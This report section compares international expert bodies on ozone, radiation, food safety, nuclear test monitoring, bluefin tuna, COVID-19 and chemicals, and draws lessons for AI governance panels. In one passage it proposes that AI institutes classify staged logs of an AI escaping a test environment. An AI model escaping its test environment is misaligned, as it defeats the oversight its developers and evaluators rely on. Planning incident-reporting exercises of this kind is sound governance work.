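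Governments extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. HFCs replaced many of the older gases and don't damage ozone, but they warm the climate. HFC production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Even here, governments must consult experts but need not act on their findings. The scientific and technology panels have shown that the air contains more HFC-23, an exceptionally strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions account for. In November 2026 governments responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking the scientists for more analysis. The treaty exempts feedstocks, ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because almost none was expected to escape. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of production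 leaks, compared with an earlier assumption of 0.5%, and that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by six to eleven years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that governments had postponed a decision on feedstocks that month.

An earlier case went better. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had agreed to stop making, were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions dropped back within about two years. This response depended on having instruments in the right places, and those instruments are now at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.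 Governments discussed new monitoring stations in November 2026 but could not agree on the arrangements.

### How much credit the ozone panels deserve

Governments signed the treaty before they set up the panels, so the panels can't be the reason it exists. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would stop, days after a NASA-led group (not one of the treaty's panels) reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 it had a fund to help poorer countries comply. For these reasons, governments might have ended CFCs even without regular assessments.

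Governments would probably have acted more slowly without the review clause, the technology panel and the adjustment procedure. The clause required them to return to the subject when new evidence was available, the panel told them how far they could go, and the procedure let them act within months. The substitutes mattered more than the clause, though, as the case of methyl bromide shows.

AI has no treaty with limits that could be tightened. The nearest equivalent to an adjustment is in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Substitutes are also scarcer. Nobody has a harmless replacement for a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, since much of the same skill makes it good at programming. Some narrower uses may have a substitute, such as a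 system that only screens hospital patients for eye disease.

The example of the solvents committee suggests that engineers from organisations that buy AI, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, could advise on such replacements. Most of these customers would be glad of a safer product that did the same work. Most of the company employees on the UN AI Panel work for firms that develop or sell AI. The customers' engineers would also have practical knowledge, but a smaller stake in the answer.

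### Radiation: from risk estimate to legal limit

The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public. Scientists named by 31 states now sit on it, as Velasco and colleagues note. Its estimates of how much a given dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer feed into the limits that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then turns those limits into standards, which its board approves. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and those it assists, but employers in a state must obey them only once the state has put them into law.

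One change to radiation limits can be traced from the original research to binding law. In the 1980s researchers recalculated the doses that survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs had received, and by then more of the survivors had developed cancer. UNSCEAR raised its risk estimates in its 1988 report. In November 1990 the ICRP adopted new recommendations that raised its estimate of a worker's added chance of fatal cancer from 1.25% to about 4% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose adjusted for harm. It also cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year to an average of 20 a year over five years. The IAEA's board approved matching standards in 1994, and the EU passed a directive in 1996. Member states had until May 2000 to apply it, 12 years after UNSCEAR's report.

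The permitted dose fell by more than half, but the tolerated risk barely changed. Under the old figures, a worker who received the maximum dose for one year took on an added risk of fatal cancer of about 0.06% (0.05 sieverts × 1.25% per sievert). Under the new figures, the added risk was 0.08% (0.02 sieverts × 4% per sievert). A government that had accepted the old limit therefore had little reason to reject the new one, since it would have had to dispute the science or admit that it now accepted a much larger risk. The United States nevertheless kept its limit of 50 millisieverts.

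The process can also move faster. In April 2011 the ICRP concluded that radiation clouds the lens of the eye at lower doses than people had thought, and cut the recommended yearly limit for workers' eyes from 150 millisieverts to an average of 20. The IAEA was already revising its standards, and its board approved a version with the new limit five months later, in September. EU members then had until February 2018, more than six years, to apply it. UNSCEAR had a smaller part in this change because the ICRP itself reviewed the evidence on the eye.

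Agreed measurement was probably the main reason the chain worked. Everyone involved uses the same unit, so a scientist in Moscow and a regulator in Paris may disagree about a limit but will mean the same thing by 20 millisieverts. They also share unusually good evidence, because researchers have followed about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of them survivors of the bombings, since 1950. UNSCEAR's narrow question also helped.

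The limits may also have been accepted smoothly for reasons that reflect less well on the expert bodies. Most radiation workers already received far less than 20 millisieverts a year, so the change cost most employers little. The ICRP, founded in 1928, was recommending limits before UNSCEAR existed, and some scientists have served on both, so the two bodies' agreement is not entirely independent.

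AI experts have no equivalent of the sievert, since test scores date quickly and do not measure harm. No body does for AI what the ICRP does for radiation, and developers set their own thresholds. If a body fixed a tolerable risk in advance, such as a given increase in an amateur's chance of making a pathogen, governments could work out what followed from each new measurement, as they did with the dose limits, without debating again how much risk to accept.

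### Food safety: a voluntary standard backed by trade law

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives has worked for the UN's food and health agencies since 1956. It evaluates additives, contaminants and traces of veterinary drugs. A sister panel, which assessed glyphosate, handles pesticides. For many substances, the committee's main result is an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The experts usually find the highest dose that has no harmful effect in animals and divide it by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people.

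Zeranol, a hormone-like drug that makes cattle grow faster, is an example of how the committee's findings become food rules. The committee set an acceptable daily intake of up to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 30 micrograms a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. The international limits allow 2 micrograms per kilogram in beef muscle and 10 in liver. Someone who ate 300 grams of muscle and 100 grams of liver every day, with residues at these limits, would consume 1.6 micrograms a day, about a twentieth of the acceptable amount.

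Governments, not the experts, adopt those limits through the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which FAO and WHO set up in the early 1960s and which almost every country has joined. For the Commission's first three decades, countries could ignore a Codex standard without consequence. That changed on 1 January 1995, when the WTO began work with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. A country whose rules conform to Codex standards is now presumed to comply with that agreement. A country that wants stricter rules must support them with a risk assessment, or other countries can challenge them.

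The growth hormones were the first big test. The EU had banned hormone-treated beef from 1989, which angered American exporters. The expert committee had concluded in 1987 that five hormones, including zeranol, were safe when farmers used them properly, but governments on the Codex commission voted down the proposed standards in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the new trade rules took effect, the commission voted again in a secret ballot and adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

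The experts' evaluation was eight years old by then, so new toxicology does not explain the result or how close it was. A standard could now decide a trade dispute, so many governments were voting on whether consumers who did not want such meat could keep it out. At the same meeting, the commission adopted principles that base standards on sound science and take other legitimate factors into account where appropriate. They let a government that accepts the health finding but objects on other grounds decline to apply a standard without blocking it for others. This was a sensible compromise, but it did not settle which factors are legitimate.

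The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO. In January 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment, but confirmed that a country may choose a stricter level of protection if it has such an assessment. The EU commissioned more research and kept the ban. From 1999 the United States imposed extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. The EU later settled by giving exporters a larger quota for beef from untreated cattle. European shoppers still don't eat hormone-treated beef, so WTO law imposed a cost on the EU for departing from the standard but did not make it comply.

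Countries adopt Codex standards more readily when the subject is less emotional, and trade law is only part of the reason. Exporters prefer to make one version of a product that every market accepts, and many smaller countries copy Codex because they can't afford to evaluate thousands of chemicals themselves. Trade law matters most in disputes, and it also raises the stakes of Codex votes. In 2012 the commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

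A similar arrangement already exists for AI. Another WTO agreement requires countries to base technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, including rules for goods that contain AI. Its reach is uncertain because it does not cover services, and people mostly use the leading models as an online service. In the EU, companies that follow officially recognised European standards are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act.

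AI has no expert body whose findings standard-setters routinely adopt. The UN AI Panel could supply findings, but it has no formal link to any standards committee. If it gained one, governments and companies would have more reason to fight over its wording. Keeping the vote in a separate body, as with food standards, at least lets everyone see whether the experts or the states changed the conclusion.

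### Nuclear testing: a monitoring system built before its treaty

Diplomats trying to ban nuclear tests needed to know from the beginning whether anyone could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. At a conference of experts in Geneva in July 1958, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. Console (2025) recounts this early history in *The GSE Story*. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, partly because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. By 1969 a study for a Swedish peace institute was proposing about 50 to 100 high-quality stations.

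In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work on international cooperation in detecting and identifying seismic events. According to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute whose scientists took part, governments appointed the members, who included Americans and Soviets. Its mandate was to design a system for exchanging data, without judging whether the system would be adequate to verify a nuclear test ban. That question would have divided the members, because a government that opposed a ban had reason to call any system inadequate. In 1984, when Cold War tensions were high, the group adopted its third report unanimously (Conference on Disarmament, 1984).

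It then tested the system in three worldwide trials. In the first, in late 1984, scientists in 37 countries sent measurements of seismic signals over weather services' telegraph network. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings through four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper written during planning for the third, describes it as an "operationally realistic" test on an unprecedented scale. The third trial began full operation in January 1995, with a single data centre near Washington. Each trial revealed faults that work on paper alone would have missed.

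Negotiations on a complete ban had opened in January 1994, after 156 states in the UN General Assembly unanimously supported them, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Under their mandate, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account, and by March they had the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994) on seismic monitoring and the third trial. The experts were refining a working network while the diplomats wrote the treaty that would rely on it. Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) drew lessons from the trial for the permanent system, which was also expected to detect sound waves in the air and sea and radioactive particles. The final design has 50 main and 120 auxiliary seismic stations.

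India blocked the treaty text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Some of the people involved continued to work on verification, including Svein Mykkeltveit, who had convened the planning of the third trial and worked for the treaty's preparatory commission from 1997 until 2019.

The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. Its monitoring system operates anyway and detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The system's staff publish what the instruments recorded but do not declare that a particular country has tested a bomb. Governments make that judgement, much as they did when the experts were only exchanging data.

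Political change, rather than the group's work, led to the ban. The group had worked for more than 17 years before negotiations began, and by the late 1960s seismologists could already detect explosions about as well as the United States had asked for in 1963. Then the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and in 1995 the nuclear powers wanted other countries to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The experts had an agreed method of measurement ready, so governments could finish negotiating in under three years. Without it, opponents could have used each unanswered technical question to delay.

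This may be the easiest of the four cases to copy in AI, because it needs neither a treaty nor agreement that there should be one. The joint tests by the national AI institutes already resemble the early seismic trials, but China is outside the network, and no negotiating forum has asked for the work. AI activity is also harder to detect from abroad. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whose scientists can record it without permission, whereas a company can train or misuse a model without producing a signal that a foreign institute could detect.

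A trial could instead test what countries choose to report. Several institutes and a Chinese laboratory could each receive logs of the same staged incidents, describe them in an agreed format, and compare their accounts. If they classified the same escape from a test environment in four different ways, they would have found a fault to fix before a real incident spread across a border.

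## Expert bodies whose findings were ignored, delayed or disputed

The commission that manages Atlantic tuna was set up by treaty and has a permanent scientific committee, and its member governments meet every year to set binding catch limits. For three years in the 2000s, those governments set limits far above what their scientists advised. The World Health Organization's experts on COVID-19 hesitated over whether to raise the alarm, and many governments ignored it when it came. Governments took more than three years to set up a UN panel on chemicals and postponed some of its most important rules.

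### Bluefin tuna: the same advice three years running

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets a yearly catch limit for Atlantic bluefin tuna, which its member governments divide among their fleets. A single fish can be worth tens of thousands of dollars in Japan. In 2006 the commission's scientific committee found that the stock in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean had declined substantially. *The Journey from Overfishing to Sustainability for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna, Thunnus thynnus* (Porch, Bonhommeau and colleagues, 2019) reports that the committee advised closing the Mediterranean fishery during the spawning season and protecting smaller fish, which would have meant a catch of about 15,000 tonnes. The committee repeated that figure in 2007 and 2008.

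| Year of the limit | Advised (tonnes) | Adopted (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 | 97% above |
| 2008 | About 15,000 | 28,500 | 90% above |
| 2009 | About 15,000 | 22,000 | 47% above |
| 2010, as first set in 2008 | About 15,000 | 19,950 | 33% above |
| 2010, as revised in 2009 | About 15,000 | 13,500 | 10% below |

Fleets were catching far more than even these limits allowed. In 2008 the scientists estimated that fleets had caught between 50,000 and 61,000 tonnes a year from the mid-1990s to 2007, nearly double what countries reported. Reported catches had dropped when the commission introduced a limit in the late 1990s, mostly because fleets stopped declaring part of their catch. A limit that relies on self-reporting can distort the data needed for the next assessment.

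The scientists had also warned that the commission's 15-year recovery plan would probably fail. ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008) recalls their advice that the stock would have only about a 50% chance of recovering by 2023 even with enough young fish and perfect enforcement, which they did not expect.

The limits that governments agreed in November 2008 could pass for a success or a failure. The account in EUbusiness promised an "immediate and significant reduction in fishing pressure", since the limit would fall by 30% in two years. The American government's press release, *United States Pushes for Strong Measures to Protect Bluefin Tuna* (2008), complained that the commission had failed "to heed scientific advice". Both were right about the numbers, because the cut was large and the limit was still much too high. (American boats fish the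 western stock, so a lower limit in the Mediterranean would have cost them nothing.)

Outside reviewers commissioned by ICCAT wrote that management of the eastern stock was "widely regarded as an international disgrace". They recommended suspending all fishing for it until countries could show that they controlled and reported their catch. Governments did not suspend fishing. In 2009 they faced a proposal to ban international trade in the fish under the convention on endangered species, which would have closed the Japanese market to Mediterranean exporters. That November the commission cut the 2010 catch limit to 13,500 tonnes, in line with the scientific advice for the first time. The proposed trade ban failed the following March, arguably because of that cut.

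The scientists' figure had not changed since 2006, so it can't explain why governments accepted it in 2009. The evidence was somewhat stronger by then because the scientists had confirmed the illegal catches, but the consequences of ignoring them had changed more. Fromentin and Rouyer (2018), in *The Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin tuna*, credit pressure from campaign groups and the public, and add that lobbyists can use the ordinary uncertainty in an assessment to discredit the science. Porch and Fromentin had chaired the 2008 work on the western and eastern stocks, so both accounts come from scientists close to the rejected advice.

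The correction went well beyond the catch limit. Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar, in *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (2016), describe international inspections, observers and a document that follows each catch to market, and call this one of the most heavily monitored fisheries in the world. They report that the estimated weight of spawning fish rose from about 150,000 tonnes in 2005–06 to 585,000 in 2013. Fromentin and Rouyer caution that nobody can measure the recovery precisely. The species moved from "Endangered" to "Least Concern" on the international Red List in 2021 (Euronews, 2021). This is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, because the list is based on the rate of decline, so a stock that has stayed very low for decades can also get the safest rating (ISSF, *What do changes to tuna ratings on the IUCN list really indicate*, 2021).

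The catch limit for 2026 to 2028 is 48,403 tonnes a year, more than three times the figure that governments once refused to accept (ICCAT, 2025). It comes from a management procedure, which SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* describes as catch levels fixed in advance for each state of the stock. Governments still needed "long and intense discussions" to adopt the limit and divide it up, but they no longer had to argue first about what the science required.

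The same commission has not managed this with yellowfin tuna. In November 2026 its members again failed to divide the catch into national shares (Bylett, 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*), although fleets have exceeded the total limit for 12 years and the scientists have repeatedly asked for such shares. *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (Ruta Pesquera, 2026) noted beforehand that bluefin quotas were not due to change at that meeting.

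Governments could apply the management procedure to AI by agreeing what a given test result would trigger before any model produces it. They would have to revise the agreement often, because AI tests stop being useful much faster than the biology of tuna changes.

### COVID-19: an alarm with two settings

Under the WHO's International Health Regulations, the Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. In January 2020 this was the only alert level in the regulations. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue recommendations to every country, but countries don't have to follow them.

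The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January. China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths, and a few other countries had found cases in travellers. The chair, Didier Houssin, said the members were split almost evenly. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency.

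The committee met again on 30 January, when China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had fewer than 100 in total. This time nearly all the members favoured declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day. Confirmed cases in China had risen almost 14-fold between the two meetings, though part of the rise came from wider testing.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former heads of government of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response in 2021. It concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It criticised the period that followed more strongly, calling February 2020 a "lost month" in which too many countries waited to see what would happen. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the regulations.

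The experts' disagreement delayed the declaration by eight days, and many governments then took no action for about 41 more. An earlier declaration would have helped the countries that were paying attention, but governments that ignored the alarm on 30 January would probably have ignored it on 22 January too.

Having only two settings still made the committee's job harder. A member who thought a disaster was quite possible but not yet likely had to vote for the full alarm or for nothing. Raising the alarm too early also does harm, because other countries may close their borders to the one that reported the outbreak, which discourages others from reporting theirs. But an intermediate level might have made it easier for the committee to put off the full alarm for another week.

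The Director-General can also declare an emergency without the committee's support. In July 2022 Tedros declared one over mpox, although the committee's members had opposed it by nine to six. This power separates the experts' judgement from the decision more clearly than a binding majority vote would, and it leaves one identifiable person responsible.

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one, for diseases that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. Negotiators had also discussed a lower "early action alert" but left it out. The reform therefore does less to address the committee's problem in January 2020 than the confusion that March, when governments responded to the word "pandemic" even though it had no legal meaning. The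 United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

The EU scientific panel's qualified alert on AI, like the WHO's old alarm, is either on or off. The UN AI Panel has no formal alarm, but it could give a level of concern in each of its briefs, with a sentence on what evidence would raise or lower it. Governments would then see concern growing before a problem became an emergency.

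### Chemicals: 39 months to found a panel

On 2 March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members decide on environmental policy, agreed to create a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Governments hoped to finish negotiating its terms by the end of 2024, but a meeting in Geneva that June ended without agreement and they missed the date. They founded the panel in Punta del Este, Uruguay, on 20 June 2025. By comparison, governments agreed on the UN AI Panel's terms 11 months after deciding to create it.

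The delay had several causes. The new panel is intergovernmental, like the IPCC, so governments were designing something they would have to run themselves. It covers products that large industries sell, and countries disagreed about how closely those industries should be involved. Developing countries wanted help with their own research and regulation in addition to reports, and governments eventually made capacity-building one of the panel's functions.

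In June 2025, governments agreed on a founding document that set out the panel's name, functions and main organs. They left much of the rest, including the rules of procedure and the conflict-of-interest policy, to the panel's first plenary, planned for February 2026 in Geneva. The rules of procedure determine whether one country can block a decision, and the conflict-of-interest policy determines whether a chemical company's toxicologist can help assess the company's products.

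In December 2026 the chemicals panel is 18 months old, and its first full assessment is probably years away. IPBES, the most similar body, approved its first single-subject assessment, on pollinators, 46 months after it was founded in April 2012. At that pace, the chemicals panel would publish in about April 2029, seven years after governments decided to create it.

Governments got a report on AI much sooner than one on chemicals, partly because they let the UN AI Panel write its own rules. That was the right choice for a subject that changes within months. Delay matters less for the chemicals panel, since many of the substances it will study have been in use for decades. But outsiders still haven't seen the AI panel's rules, whereas the chemicals negotiators argued about theirs in the open.

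### What research finds in common

Governments ignored or delayed experts for different reasons in these three cases, and researchers have looked for more general explanations. The Global Environmental Assessment project at Harvard, which began in the mid-1990s, compared case studies of who used and who ignored assessments on subjects such as acid rain, climate, biodiversity and El Niño. The three tests of credibility, relevance and legitimacy came out of this work.

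The project's main volume, *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, also concludes that influence depends more on the process than on the printed report. People who take part in an assessment can ask about what they need to know and learn why the experts believe what they do. Anthony Patt, one of the contributors, and two colleagues tested a similar idea in Zimbabwe and found that farmers who had attended a short workshop on seasonal forecasts were significantly more likely to use them than farmers who had heard the same forecasts in other ways. The result may not apply to ministers, but a Dialogue at which the UN AI Panel presents its findings and governments ask no questions would lack the exchange that a workshop allows.

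In *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), the American political scientist Peter Haas used interviews and documents to trace how, from the 1970s, rival states around that sea came to cooperate against pollution. He found that a network of marine scientists and officials who shared beliefs about the causes of pollution and its remedies had gained posts and influence in several governments. He called this network an epistemic community. Countries where it was strong adopted tougher controls. Algeria first suspected that environmental rules were a way to keep poor countries poor, but became a supporter after such experts gained influence there.

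Haas and others extended the idea in 1992 to subjects including ozone, nuclear arms control, food aid and whaling. They argued that experts have the most influence when leaders are unsure what to do and the experts agree. Whale biologists, however, never gained enough influence to control policy. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in this theory, since a government may appoint marine ecologists because it has already decided to clean up the sea.

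In a 2017 article, Ranjit Lall of Oxford studied international organisations as a whole rather than panels. He compared performance ratings for about 50 organisations, taken largely from evaluations by donor governments, with measures of each organisation's independence, and added case studies of the UN's food agencies. Organisations performed better when their staff had real freedom from member states in setting policy, because states tend to use an organisation to pursue their own narrow interests. That freedom came from doing work too technical for governments to supervise closely and from alliances with outside partners, such as charities, that had reasons to defend the organisation, rather than from formal rules.

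This is the only large statistical comparison of the four, but most of the organisations in it deliver aid or run programmes, and donors' ratings may reflect their own preferences. Lall later co-wrote the Oxford proposal for an AI panel, under which two-thirds of a council of states could change the experts' wording. That rule is in some tension with his finding, though perhaps less so if formal rules matter less than practice.

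In a UN University brief of December 2025, Velasco and colleagues compare the mandates, structures and trade-offs of UNSCEAR, the IPCC and IPBES, without using statistics or interviews. They recommend separating assessment from regulation and making the institution permanent but adaptable. They contrast panels created by the General Assembly, which have authority but respond slowly, with a marine pollution group that UN agencies set up themselves. The group's 15 to 20 experts can meet quickly about a new threat, but their advice must pass through several agencies before it reaches governments.

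The brief also states that negotiators use an expert body's findings more when the General Assembly has mandated the body directly. Its own examples don't support this, since the IPCC and IPBES, which have had the clearest effects on negotiations, both began outside the Assembly and won its support afterwards. The brief calls the choice of an independent panel for AI a good one. That may well be correct, but the lead author has an interest in the panel, as head of AI policy at the UN office that coordinates its secretariat.

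### Did the successful panels have easier subjects?

It is hard to tell from any of this research whether a panel succeeded because it was well designed or because its problem was easy. The ozone panels could point to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and radiation experts had a shared unit of measurement. An AI body that copied every feature of those panels might still fail, because the features may have worked only on problems that were already close to a solution.

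In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues scored 14 international arrangements on how far countries' interests clashed, how good the available knowledge was, and how much the arrangement achieved. Arrangements were less likely to succeed when interests clashed, and least likely when knowledge was also poor. Many questions about AI involve both problems. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, though, and 14 cases are too few to isolate the effect of a single design feature.

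Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008 and involved more than 400 experts. It favoured farming methods that work with natural ecosystems and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia, all major exporters of farm products, rejected the final result. The number of experts and the rigour of their work did not help once the conclusions went against an industry that mattered to those governments.

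ICCAT rejected its scientific committee's advice on bluefin tuna in 2008 and followed it in 2009. Because the treaty, the committee and the fish stock were the same in both years, this case is better evidence than most comparisons between different panels. It suggests that a threat to trade, combined with reliable monitoring, can make governments take advice they already have. It also shows that expert advice can succeed when governments' interests clash, since they fought hard over the catch.

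Nobody has tested any of these conditions on AI bodies because the bodies are too new. The table lists each condition alongside the state of AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Where it comes from | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users take part in the work | Harvard project | Weak at the UN. Nominees from about 30 countries and organisations comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report |
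| The audience finds the work credible, relevant and fair | Harvard project | Mixed. Most governments back the UN AI Panel, but the United States, home of most leading developers, does not |
| Experts agree | Haas | On the fast rise in capabilities, yes. On the danger of a severe loss of control, no |
| Experts hold posts in government | Haas | Mainly in countries with a national AI institute |
| Leaders are unsure and want advice | Haas | Many raise AI in speeches, but few referred to the UN AI Panel's findings in Geneva |
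| Independence from states in practice | Lall | The UN AI Panel publishes without approval, but governments review its future in September 2027 |
| Outside allies with reasons to defend the body | Lall | Few so far. Independent evaluators could be allies, but they rely on companies for access |
| Assessment separate from regulation | Velasco and colleagues | Yes at the UN; less so in the EU, whose panel helps a regulator |
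| Secure funding | Velasco and colleagues | No. The UN AI Panel relied on three governments and a foundation for its first report |
| Interests that don't clash badly | Miles and Underdal | Poor. Companies and countries are racing each other, and general-purpose models have few substitutes |
| Reliable monitoring | Bluefin tuna | Poor. Developers hold most of the evidence and choose much of what outsiders see |
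| A cost for ignoring the advice | Bluefin tuna | None at the UN. In the EU, an alert forces a decision, which can be to do nothing |
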